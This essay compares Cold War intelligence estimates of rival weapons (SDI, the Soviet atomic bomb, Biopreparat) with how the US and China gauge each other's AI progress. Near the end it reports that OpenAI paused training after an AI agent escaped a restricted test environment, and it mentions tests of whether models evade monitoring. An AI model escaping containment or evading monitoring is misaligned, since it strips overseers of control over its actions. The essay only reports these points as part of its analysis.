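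Intermediate-range missiles were also the easiest to separate from SDI. Soviet SS-20s could not reach most of the United States, so giving them up did little to weaken a Soviet attack against an American shield. In return, the United States would give up its Pershing II missiles in Europe. Soviet designers had been planning for A-135 to stop up to 35 of them.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington in December 1987. Cuts in long-range missiles were harder to negotiate. On 27 November, shortly before the summit, the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* predicted that Moscow would not carry out such cuts without clearly defined limits on SDI. The analysts saw no prospect of this changing because they thought Gorbachev could not risk looking careless about Soviet security.

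According to Podvig, the Soviet Union effectively dropped the issue at that summit, although its negotiators did not formally retreat until 1989. The CIA had described Soviet anti-satellite and missile-defence programmes as "at best" stopgaps against SDI, but Soviet leaders seem to have had more faith in their countermeasures. A footnote to the CIA paper recorded the view that opposition in Congress might be enough to reassure Moscow without formal limits, which was closer to what happened.

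### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

In a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, Lazzari (2008) describes three views of how SDI affected the end of the Cold War. One is that SDI was a primary cause, because it confronted Soviet leaders with a race they could not win. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote in 1992 that it "may well have pushed them over the edge." Another is that SDI prolonged the conflict by obstructing arms control. Lazzari favours a third view, that SDI gave Gorbachev one more incentive to negotiate but that Gorbachev would probably have sought an end to the Cold War without it.

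Part of the disagreement is about which event marked the end of the Cold War. Lazzari chooses the missile treaty of December 1987, so he mainly has to explain why Gorbachev signed it. Someone who chooses the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 or the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 needs a longer chain of causes to connect it to SDI.

Podvig's documents weaken the claim that SDI brought Moscow back to arms talks. The two sides agreed in November 1984 to resume talks, before Soviet military planners had specifically considered SDI, and Moscow returned with much the same positions it had held in 1983. It insisted on discussing space weapons because of its general view of missile defences, not because of SDI.

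Reykjavik looks like better evidence for SDI's influence, since Gorbachev offered enormous cuts if Reagan would restrict it. He may have offered the cuts to stop SDI, or he may have wanted the cuts themselves, with SDI as an obstacle. He withdrew the offer when Reagan refused, which fits either reading, but his later conduct favours the second. By the end of 1987 he had effectively dropped the demand for limits on SDI and was still pursuing cuts, which he would have had little reason to do if he had wanted them only as a way to stop the programme.

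The economic argument is harder to settle. Podvig found few new projects in the Soviet response, and most never got beyond paper research. The expensive projects, such as Energiya and the Moscow defence, had begun long before SDI. He therefore thinks it unlikely that the response put measurable stress on the economy. He relies on what the engineers built and tested because he considers Soviet cost figures very unreliable.

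But Gorbachev could have feared the cost of a future arms race even if the Soviet Union had not yet spent the money. Yonas quotes him as saying before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was "already at the limit of our possibilities". Podvig goes too far in claiming that cost was very low on the leaders' list of concerns at the time. In a later study, he acknowledges that they were extremely worried about the burden of military spending, although officials did not discuss the efficiency of weapons programmes much until about 1988.

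On this evidence, SDI probably gave Gorbachev another reason to want to end the arms race, but also made it harder to end. It gave the defence industry an argument for larger budgets and against cuts, and it blocked an agreement in 1986. The case for SDI as the main cause is weak, because the actual spending was small and Gorbachev had other reasons to negotiate.

### The missiles that outlasted SDI

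Some American supporters of missile defence had hoped it would persuade the Soviet Union to stop investing in ballistic missiles. Instead, it encouraged that investment. The Soviet projects that survived longest were mostly simple weapons for getting past a defence or destroying its satellites.

| Project | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser in space to attack satellites | Work stopped by September 1987 |
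| Kaskad and Kamin | Interceptors and mines in space | Still active in 1990, then probably ended |
| IS-MU | Ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite weapon for higher orbits | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| Albatros | Missile with a gliding warhead | Missile cancelled in 1989, glider kept |

The Soviet Union began Albatros, an intercontinental missile project, in February 1987 as an answer to SDI. The missile's glider would spend most of its flight inside the atmosphere, where a defence built to hit warheads in space would have trouble finding it. According to Podvig, the design bureau also wanted the project because it was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development.

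When the Soviet government cancelled the Albatros missile, it ordered a simpler one with a single warhead from two other bureaus. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia completed the new missile as the Topol-M and put the first two in silos in 1997. The glider flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004, this time in response to planned US missile defences. By the time of Podvig's study, Russia expected to deploy it after 2018.

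## When a rival's new weapon was underestimated, and how much insurance to buy

Soviet and American estimators both expected too much of beam weapons. Either governments usually exaggerate a rival's unproven technology, or beam weapons may be a misleading example, famous because the fears came to nothing. American analysts underestimated the Soviet effort to build a first atomic bomb, and Western governments partly underestimated Soviet biological weapons.

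### Mid-1953

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast through three years of documents, as it became more precise but less accurate.

| Document | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
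| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | No single date, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The forecast persisted even after the test. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause. Yet on 20 September another CIA paper repeated the mid-1953 date, according to Burr (2009), editor of a collection of declassified documents on the test. President Truman announced the explosion three days later.

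The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that October that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had called "remotely possible". The error was almost four years if counted from the estimate's most probable date. Fay (2014) objects that intelligence estimates are not meant to predict. But when an agency names a most probable date, it encourages its readers to plan around it. Some of those readers were even more complacent than the CIA; according to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and Truman thought it would never succeed.

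### Thirty tons of calcium a month

The physicists and engineers who followed the Soviet atomic project for the CIA had hoped to track it through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible. They turned to the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich Soviet deposits, and the United States and Britain controlled most of the high-grade ore elsewhere. The analysts did not know that by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals.

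Evidence from Germany should have worried them. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium this pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that so much of it could have had no other use. It was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

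At that rate, the 2,200 tons of uranium that the analysts thought the Soviet Union had in reserve would have lasted about three years. They trusted the geology instead of inferring that the reserves were larger than they thought. In a report of 1 June 1947, they concluded that the programme was "not proceeding well" and had enough metal only for a small pilot reactor. They had some support for this, since the CIA also learned that the Soviet leadership was unhappy with the project's progress that summer. Still, they dismissed a very good technical clue, whereas Keegan's team later believed too much on the strength of scattered ones.

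The same report's worst case assumed that the Soviet Union would advance from then on as fast as the United States had. The Americans had taken 31 months to go from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report called "the absolute lower limit", but the first Soviet test came four months earlier.

Steury concludes that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet project, but the timetable based on it was nearly right. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, five months before the report, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The worst-case estimate was wrong mainly because it counted from too late a date. The close match is partly luck, since Soviet engineers had worse ore than the Americans but had help from spies.

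Burr estimates that that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, within the range that analysts gave in 1946. Espionage can explain why the test came before the earliest date, but not why the agencies settled on 1953.

In 1948 the CIA admitted that it had underestimated Soviet uranium and raised its forecast of the future Soviet stockpile, but it did not change its date for the first bomb. A State Department note to the estimate of 1 July 1949 reported "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which slows the neutrons in a reactor. If Soviet engineers relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Pure graphite also slows neutrons, and although the Americans had not heard even a rumour of it in the Soviet programme, the note warned that they could not rule it out. According to the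 Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, a graphite reactor made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

The note also explained that military planners used these estimates and "place a premium on being safe", so the analysts assumed that Soviet engineers would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Even so, the date the analysts predicted was too late. A worst-case estimate allows only for the uncertainties that analysts have noticed, and these analysts did not seriously doubt their uranium figures.

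After the surprise, at least one service overcorrected. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a less clear case, because Western analysts knew it existed. But they underestimated its size and missed part of its purpose.

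The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing or producing such weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) said flatly that the Soviet Union was violating it. The booklet traced a 1979 anthrax outbreak to a military institute in Sverdlovsk and said that the Defence Ministry was using genetic engineering to improve its germs. But it described production plants under military control and weapons for "the tactical battlefield".

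In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and that about 15,000 more people worked at the Defence Ministry's own laboratories. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole biological weapons programme. He writes that the production plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of being ordered to.

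Davis served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff and helped to debrief Pasechnik. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalls that analysts already "knew quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about the weapons. His heart sank when he learned that much of the programme was strategic. It included plague and smallpox, which could spread from person to person through a large civilian population.

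American analysts had seen part of the disguise. The 1986 booklet said that Soviet leaders had made biotechnology a top priority in 1974, but described this as a civilian effort that the military was exploiting. According to Davis, the Politburo was setting up Biopreparat at about that time, and civilian projects never made up much more than 15 per cent of Biopreparat's work.

Davis blames the underestimate on what he calls "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. After the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks and reassigned or retired their experts. Many people also came to believe, wrongly, that the American weapons had not worked. Smith offers a more technical reason. A nuclear programme gives off many distinctive signs that sensors can detect from far away, but learning about germ weapons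 usually requires access to the people or the buildings.

After the Soviet biological weapons program was exposed, some claims may have exaggerated it. Davis writes that missiles with plague warheads were ready for launch before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of any such warhead on an intercontinental missile. He describes sprayers and small bombs carried by aircraft that could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska. The records that could settle this are probably still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. Leitenberg's account is safer for now because Davis does not give the evidence for his claim.

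The Soviet government kept denying everything. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990, and that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later replied, "We have no biological weapons." In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four sites. The hosts had cleaned them thoroughly, but at Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis noticed dents all over the inside of the door to a steel test chamber. The staff said that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. The visit left the team more suspicious than before, whereas an arranged visit to Sary Shagan had made the lasers there look less dangerous.

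Soviet leaders made their own mistake about germ weapons. Davis writes that they did not believe the United States would be so foolish as to give up its arsenal. American officials had encouraged this error by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret programme continued. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, doubts that it affected their decisions. Zilinskas points to a domestic motive, since Soviet biologists could get support for genetic engineering by promising the military better weapons.

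### The German bomb

During the Second World War, the Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb, though Germany was nowhere near building one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and from 1940 it held the Norwegian plant that made most of the world's heavy water.

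In late 1943 the US Army created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg in November 1944 and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following April the team reached Heisenberg's last reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in south-western Germany. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved more than two years earlier. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and had given up control of the research.

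The exaggeration has persisted. Steury remarks in passing that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, which does not fit what Alsos found.

### What separates the cases

The Allies expected a German atomic bomb too soon and a Soviet one too late, although the physics was the same. One difference is that in 1939 nobody knew whether such a weapon would work. By the end of 1945 everyone knew it did, so Soviet engineers did not risk spending years on something impossible. Prejudice probably mattered too. Many Allied physicists had studied with the Germans and respected them, whereas Truman, according to War on the Rocks, wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed to build a bomb.

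| Feared weapon | Had anyone built one? | What estimators had to go on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | No | Famous scientists, uranium, heavy water | Too high |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Yes, in 1945 | Ore surveys, calcium shipments | Almost four years too late |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, the United States before 1969 | An anthrax outbreak, military institutes | Right that they existed, too low on scale |
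| Soviet particle beam | No | Buildings, burning hydrogen | Too high |
| SDI weapons | No | Speeches, budgets, published research | Too high |

In this small group of cases, analysts overestimated weapons that nobody had built and underestimated those that some country had already built. This makes some sense, because a weapon that has never worked anywhere may be impossible for any country to build, and a worried analyst can easily forget that. Once one country has succeeded, a rival needs mainly money, materials and time, and it can hide all three.

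But the pattern doesn't hold in other cases. Moscow overestimated an American germ-weapons programme, although programmes of that kind had certainly existed. In the 1950s some American officials feared a "bomber gap", although bombers were a proven technology. Smith reports that U-2 spy plane photographs showed there was no gap. He also describes an underestimate. CIA measurements revealed that Soviet radars could detect low-flying aircraft far better than analysts had estimated, so the Air Force had to change its bombers' wartime routes.

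Concealment can also lead analysts to either underestimate or overestimate a weapon. It hid the scale of Biopreparat, but it also hid the nuclear rocket work at Semipalatinsk, which Keegan mistook for a beam weapon program. Access to insiders or their papers did the most to correct estimates of the German bomb and Soviet germ weapons. Even so, the CIA gave too little weight to reports from an excellent source inside the Bitterfeld plant.

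Five cases are too few to give a reliable error rate. Three of the five estimates in the table were too high. Even if the five were a random sample of all estimates of new weapons, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of overestimates would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. They are not a random sample, because historians and Congress examine estimates that were badly wrong, not ones that were about right.

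An underestimate can be exposed in a day, when the weapon explodes, but an overestimate may seem prudent for decades because its author can always say that the weapon is merely late. There may also be secret programmes that no defector like Pasechnik ever revealed, and those underestimates are missing from the record. The cases show that governments can err badly in both directions, but not which error is more common.

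### When a hedge is worth its price

A government that does not know which way it is wrong can still decide how much protection to buy. Suppose that a hedge costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the rival's weapon appeared, and that the probability of the weapon appearing is p. Without the hedge, the expected loss is p × L. The hedge is therefore worth buying when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2 per cent. A government that puts the chance of a Soviet beam weapon at 5 per cent should pay for the research, since it spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 2.5. If the research would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent, and the research is still worth buying.

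An official who supports the research on these grounds is making a sound purchase, but falsely telling Congress that the weapon is likely can lead to a bad purchase later. Suppose the next proposal is a full defence that costs 30. It is worth buying only if the chance of the weapon is above 30/50, or 60 per cent. Someone who has come to believe that the chance is 70 per cent will buy the defence, even though the chance is only 5 per cent.

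The United States made a good hedge of this kind before the first Soviet nuclear test. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted one to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", although analysts thought a Soviet test was years away. According to Burr, a provisional network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, months before the Soviet test. If officials had timed the network for the date analysts thought most probable, they might have missed the test.

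### Adding the rival's reaction

Air filters on a weather plane threaten nobody, but other hedges look to a rival like preparations for attack, and the harm done by the rival's reaction has to be included in C. If the research costs 1 but provokes a reaction that does 9 worth of harm, C is 10 and the threshold rises from 2 to 20 per cent. If the chance of the weapon is 5 per cent, the government should then no longer buy the hedge. SDI provoked reactions of this kind, including a gliding warhead that Russia kept developing long after work on the lasers had ended.

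The American atomic bomb began partly as insurance against a German one. Given what the Allies knew in 1942, this was a reasonable precaution, even though Germany never built a bomb. But the project's success led Stalin to make a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in 1945, a drawback that hardly anyone could have considered when it began.

One weakness of the formula is that L is a guess, often a wilder one than p, because nobody has experienced the loss. Raising L from 50 to 5,000 lowers the threshold for a hedge costing 1 from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. An advocate who cannot show that a weapon is likely can describe a worse disaster instead, and a large enough imagined loss will justify almost any programme, even at a very low probability.

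Budgets limit how much insurance a government can buy. A hundred unlikely weapons might each seem to justify spending $1 million, but a government with only $20 million must choose among them, so it still has to compare their probabilities.

A second limit comes from applying the same imagination to the hedge. A programme that frightens a rival may itself slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe as bad as the one it is supposed to prevent. If it adds a probability q of losing L, then it is worth buying only when

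p × L > C + q × L, or p > C/L + q

The threshold never falls below q, however large L is. If C is 1, L is 5,000 and q is 3 per cent, a hedge against a weapon with a 2 per cent chance of appearing is a bad purchase, because it creates more danger than it removes. Estimating q is at least as hard as estimating p, since it depends on what frightened people in another capital will do.

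## What the United States and China can see of each other's AI progress

A government has to estimate how advanced a rival's AI is before deciding how much to do to protect itself against it. American and Chinese officials have much better evidence than Keegan had in 1977, when his case rested mainly on satellite evidence about one site. They can read each other's research papers and test each other's products. But most of this evidence concerns models that companies have released, and their most capable models are often still unreleased.

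### Testing a model that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on rented computers and test it for weeks without the developer knowing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access instead.

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

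1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, the age of GPT-5, because V4 Pro performed most like that model.

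DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only two months. Both results can be accurate because they came from different tests. In three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so close to the maximum that almost no difference could appear. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Unpublished tests are more trustworthy because a model cannot have seen the questions in training. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

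Outside testers can also underestimate a model by using it badly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt that the company recommended.

The choice of task mattered even more for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that the model had "all but erased" the American lead and had beaten the best American models at building the visible part of websites. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that it scored 1,543 on a private test of office work, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,574. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons.

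Hacking tests gave a very different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An official worried about cyberattacks should give these results more weight than the website test.

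Chinese testers have a harder job measuring American models. CAISI tested those models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. A tester in Beijing who can use only the public version will find that it refuses some hacking tasks, and may mistake those refusals for a lack of ability.

### Four months or eight?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, American companies have made every leading model since 2023. A separate analysis and a Mozilla report both compare open-weight models with closed ones. Tom's Hardware covers the Mozilla report in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

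| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro on its own choice of tests, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking alone, July 2026 | About 4 months |
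| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight and American models | 4 months |

Leaving out DeepSeek's own figure, the 2026 estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind. They measure the gap between public releases, which changes whenever either side releases something. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

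Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. A percentage depends on the difficulty of the test. V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in one mathematics competition and 34 points behind on PortBench. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

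Even a reliable estimate of how many months Chinese models are behind does not explain why they are behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States. Their main concern is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A company that only copied might stay seven months behind for years, and so might an independent competitor that started seven months late and progressed at the same speed. If American companies slowed down, the copier would have to slow down too, but the independent competitor would catch up.

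### DeepSeek as a test of American estimates

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had led a US government commission on AI, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On DeepSeek's published tests of mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model of this kind, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

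Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. Yet DeepSeek had hidden very little. In December 2024 it had published V3, the model underlying R1, with a detailed technical report. American analysts could learn this without defectors or spy planes, but few investors or politicians were paying attention.

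Schmidt's estimate of the gap was too high, judging by the models each country had released. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. A single release can disprove a claim that a country is years away from making such a model, though it cannot prove that the whole country has caught up.

Many people then overcorrected by treating DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million as the cost of building a leading model. DeepSeek had multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and noted in its report that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1. CAISI later found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security and cost. Other Chinese companies have since produced strong models. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking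 to be the best Chinese model so far, and saw it as a sign of "growing depth" in the country's AI industry.

### Papers, chips, money and staff

Published research shows what a country's scientists know. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, China produced 41 per cent of the top AI papers, while the United States produced 50 major models to China's 30. But papers are a poor guide to which country will build the better model, because a laboratory in California can use a method from Beijing as soon as it is published. Companies also withhold whatever they consider too valuable to publish.

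Chips and data centres are harder to hide. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, and trade records give some idea of how many chips a country has bought. But smuggled chips do not appear in official sales figures, and nobody can tell from a photograph whether a data centre is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Outsiders have misjudged even American companies in this way. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. Outside estimates had been far higher.

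By a rough calculation, this requires only a small installation. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip first sold in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 of these chips would take about 29 days to do 10²⁶ calculations, and 10,000 chips would take about 290 days. A country with far fewer chips than its rival could therefore train a strong model, though it would have fewer left for experiments and customers.

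Spending figures have a similar weakness. Caixin Global reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, but that figure excludes government money, which probably matters more in China. Stock-market listings help a little. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI's assessment puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. By July investors valued the company at $65 billion, but that valuation reflects their hopes more than the quality of its models.

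Hiring is the weakest evidence of AI progress because it doesn't show whether a company's latest experiments worked. Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, and public career histories show who has moved from an American laboratory to a Chinese one. tilmanr and Schaeffer count such returnees among the ways American knowledge reaches China.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, its latest release. Faisal reports that Anthropic, too, was using the most advanced model in its figures only internally.

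This matters because the public gap can differ widely from the real one. Suppose that Chinese companies release a given capability G months after American ones. If American companies had that capability u months before release and Chinese companies had it c months before, then

internal gap = G + u − c

Suppose the public gap is six months. If American companies release models five months after building them and Chinese companies wait one month, the internal gap is ten months. If those delays are reversed, it is two months. American officials can ask their own companies about the American delay but have to guess the Chinese one, and Chinese officials have the opposite problem. American companies have disclosed that they hold better models back. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to release quickly, to win customers from better-known rivals, which suggests that their delay is short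 but doesn't establish it.

The blind spot is especially serious if companies use their internal models for AI research, because a model no outsider has tested could then be speeding up work on its successor.

Foreign governments cannot easily tell when an AI company has paused development, either. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. An analyst in Beijing who saw no new model from a company for several months could not tell whether it had paused, failed or succeeded in secret.

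### A capability without a unit

Cold War analysts could agree on what a missile's range or a laser's power meant, but AI capability has no agreed unit. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

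When a model gives the next piece of text a probability p, its loss is −log p. Companies publish the average loss over a large body of text, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1. An analyst could not have predicted from those numbers that the later model could do original mathematics.

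On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, using perplexity as a shared measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's figures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Faisal gives the figures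 Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises another of his points, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

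The figures can't be compared between companies either, because each company tests its models on its own text and reports the results in its own units. Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, as well as a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the laboratories to check models that outsiders cannot use.

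Outsiders could still learn something from a model's perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for closed models, but if it held, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. American analysts could use Ivanov's approach on Chinese models whose weights are public, but Chinese analysts cannot use it on GPT-6.2 and have to rely on what OpenAI publishes.

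Analysts could also be badly misled if they tracked only loss. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Such an analyst would have thought the company was making little progress, even as its models became far more capable.

### What Washington says it is pursuing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted the government to give long-term contracts to leading AI and data-centre companies. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

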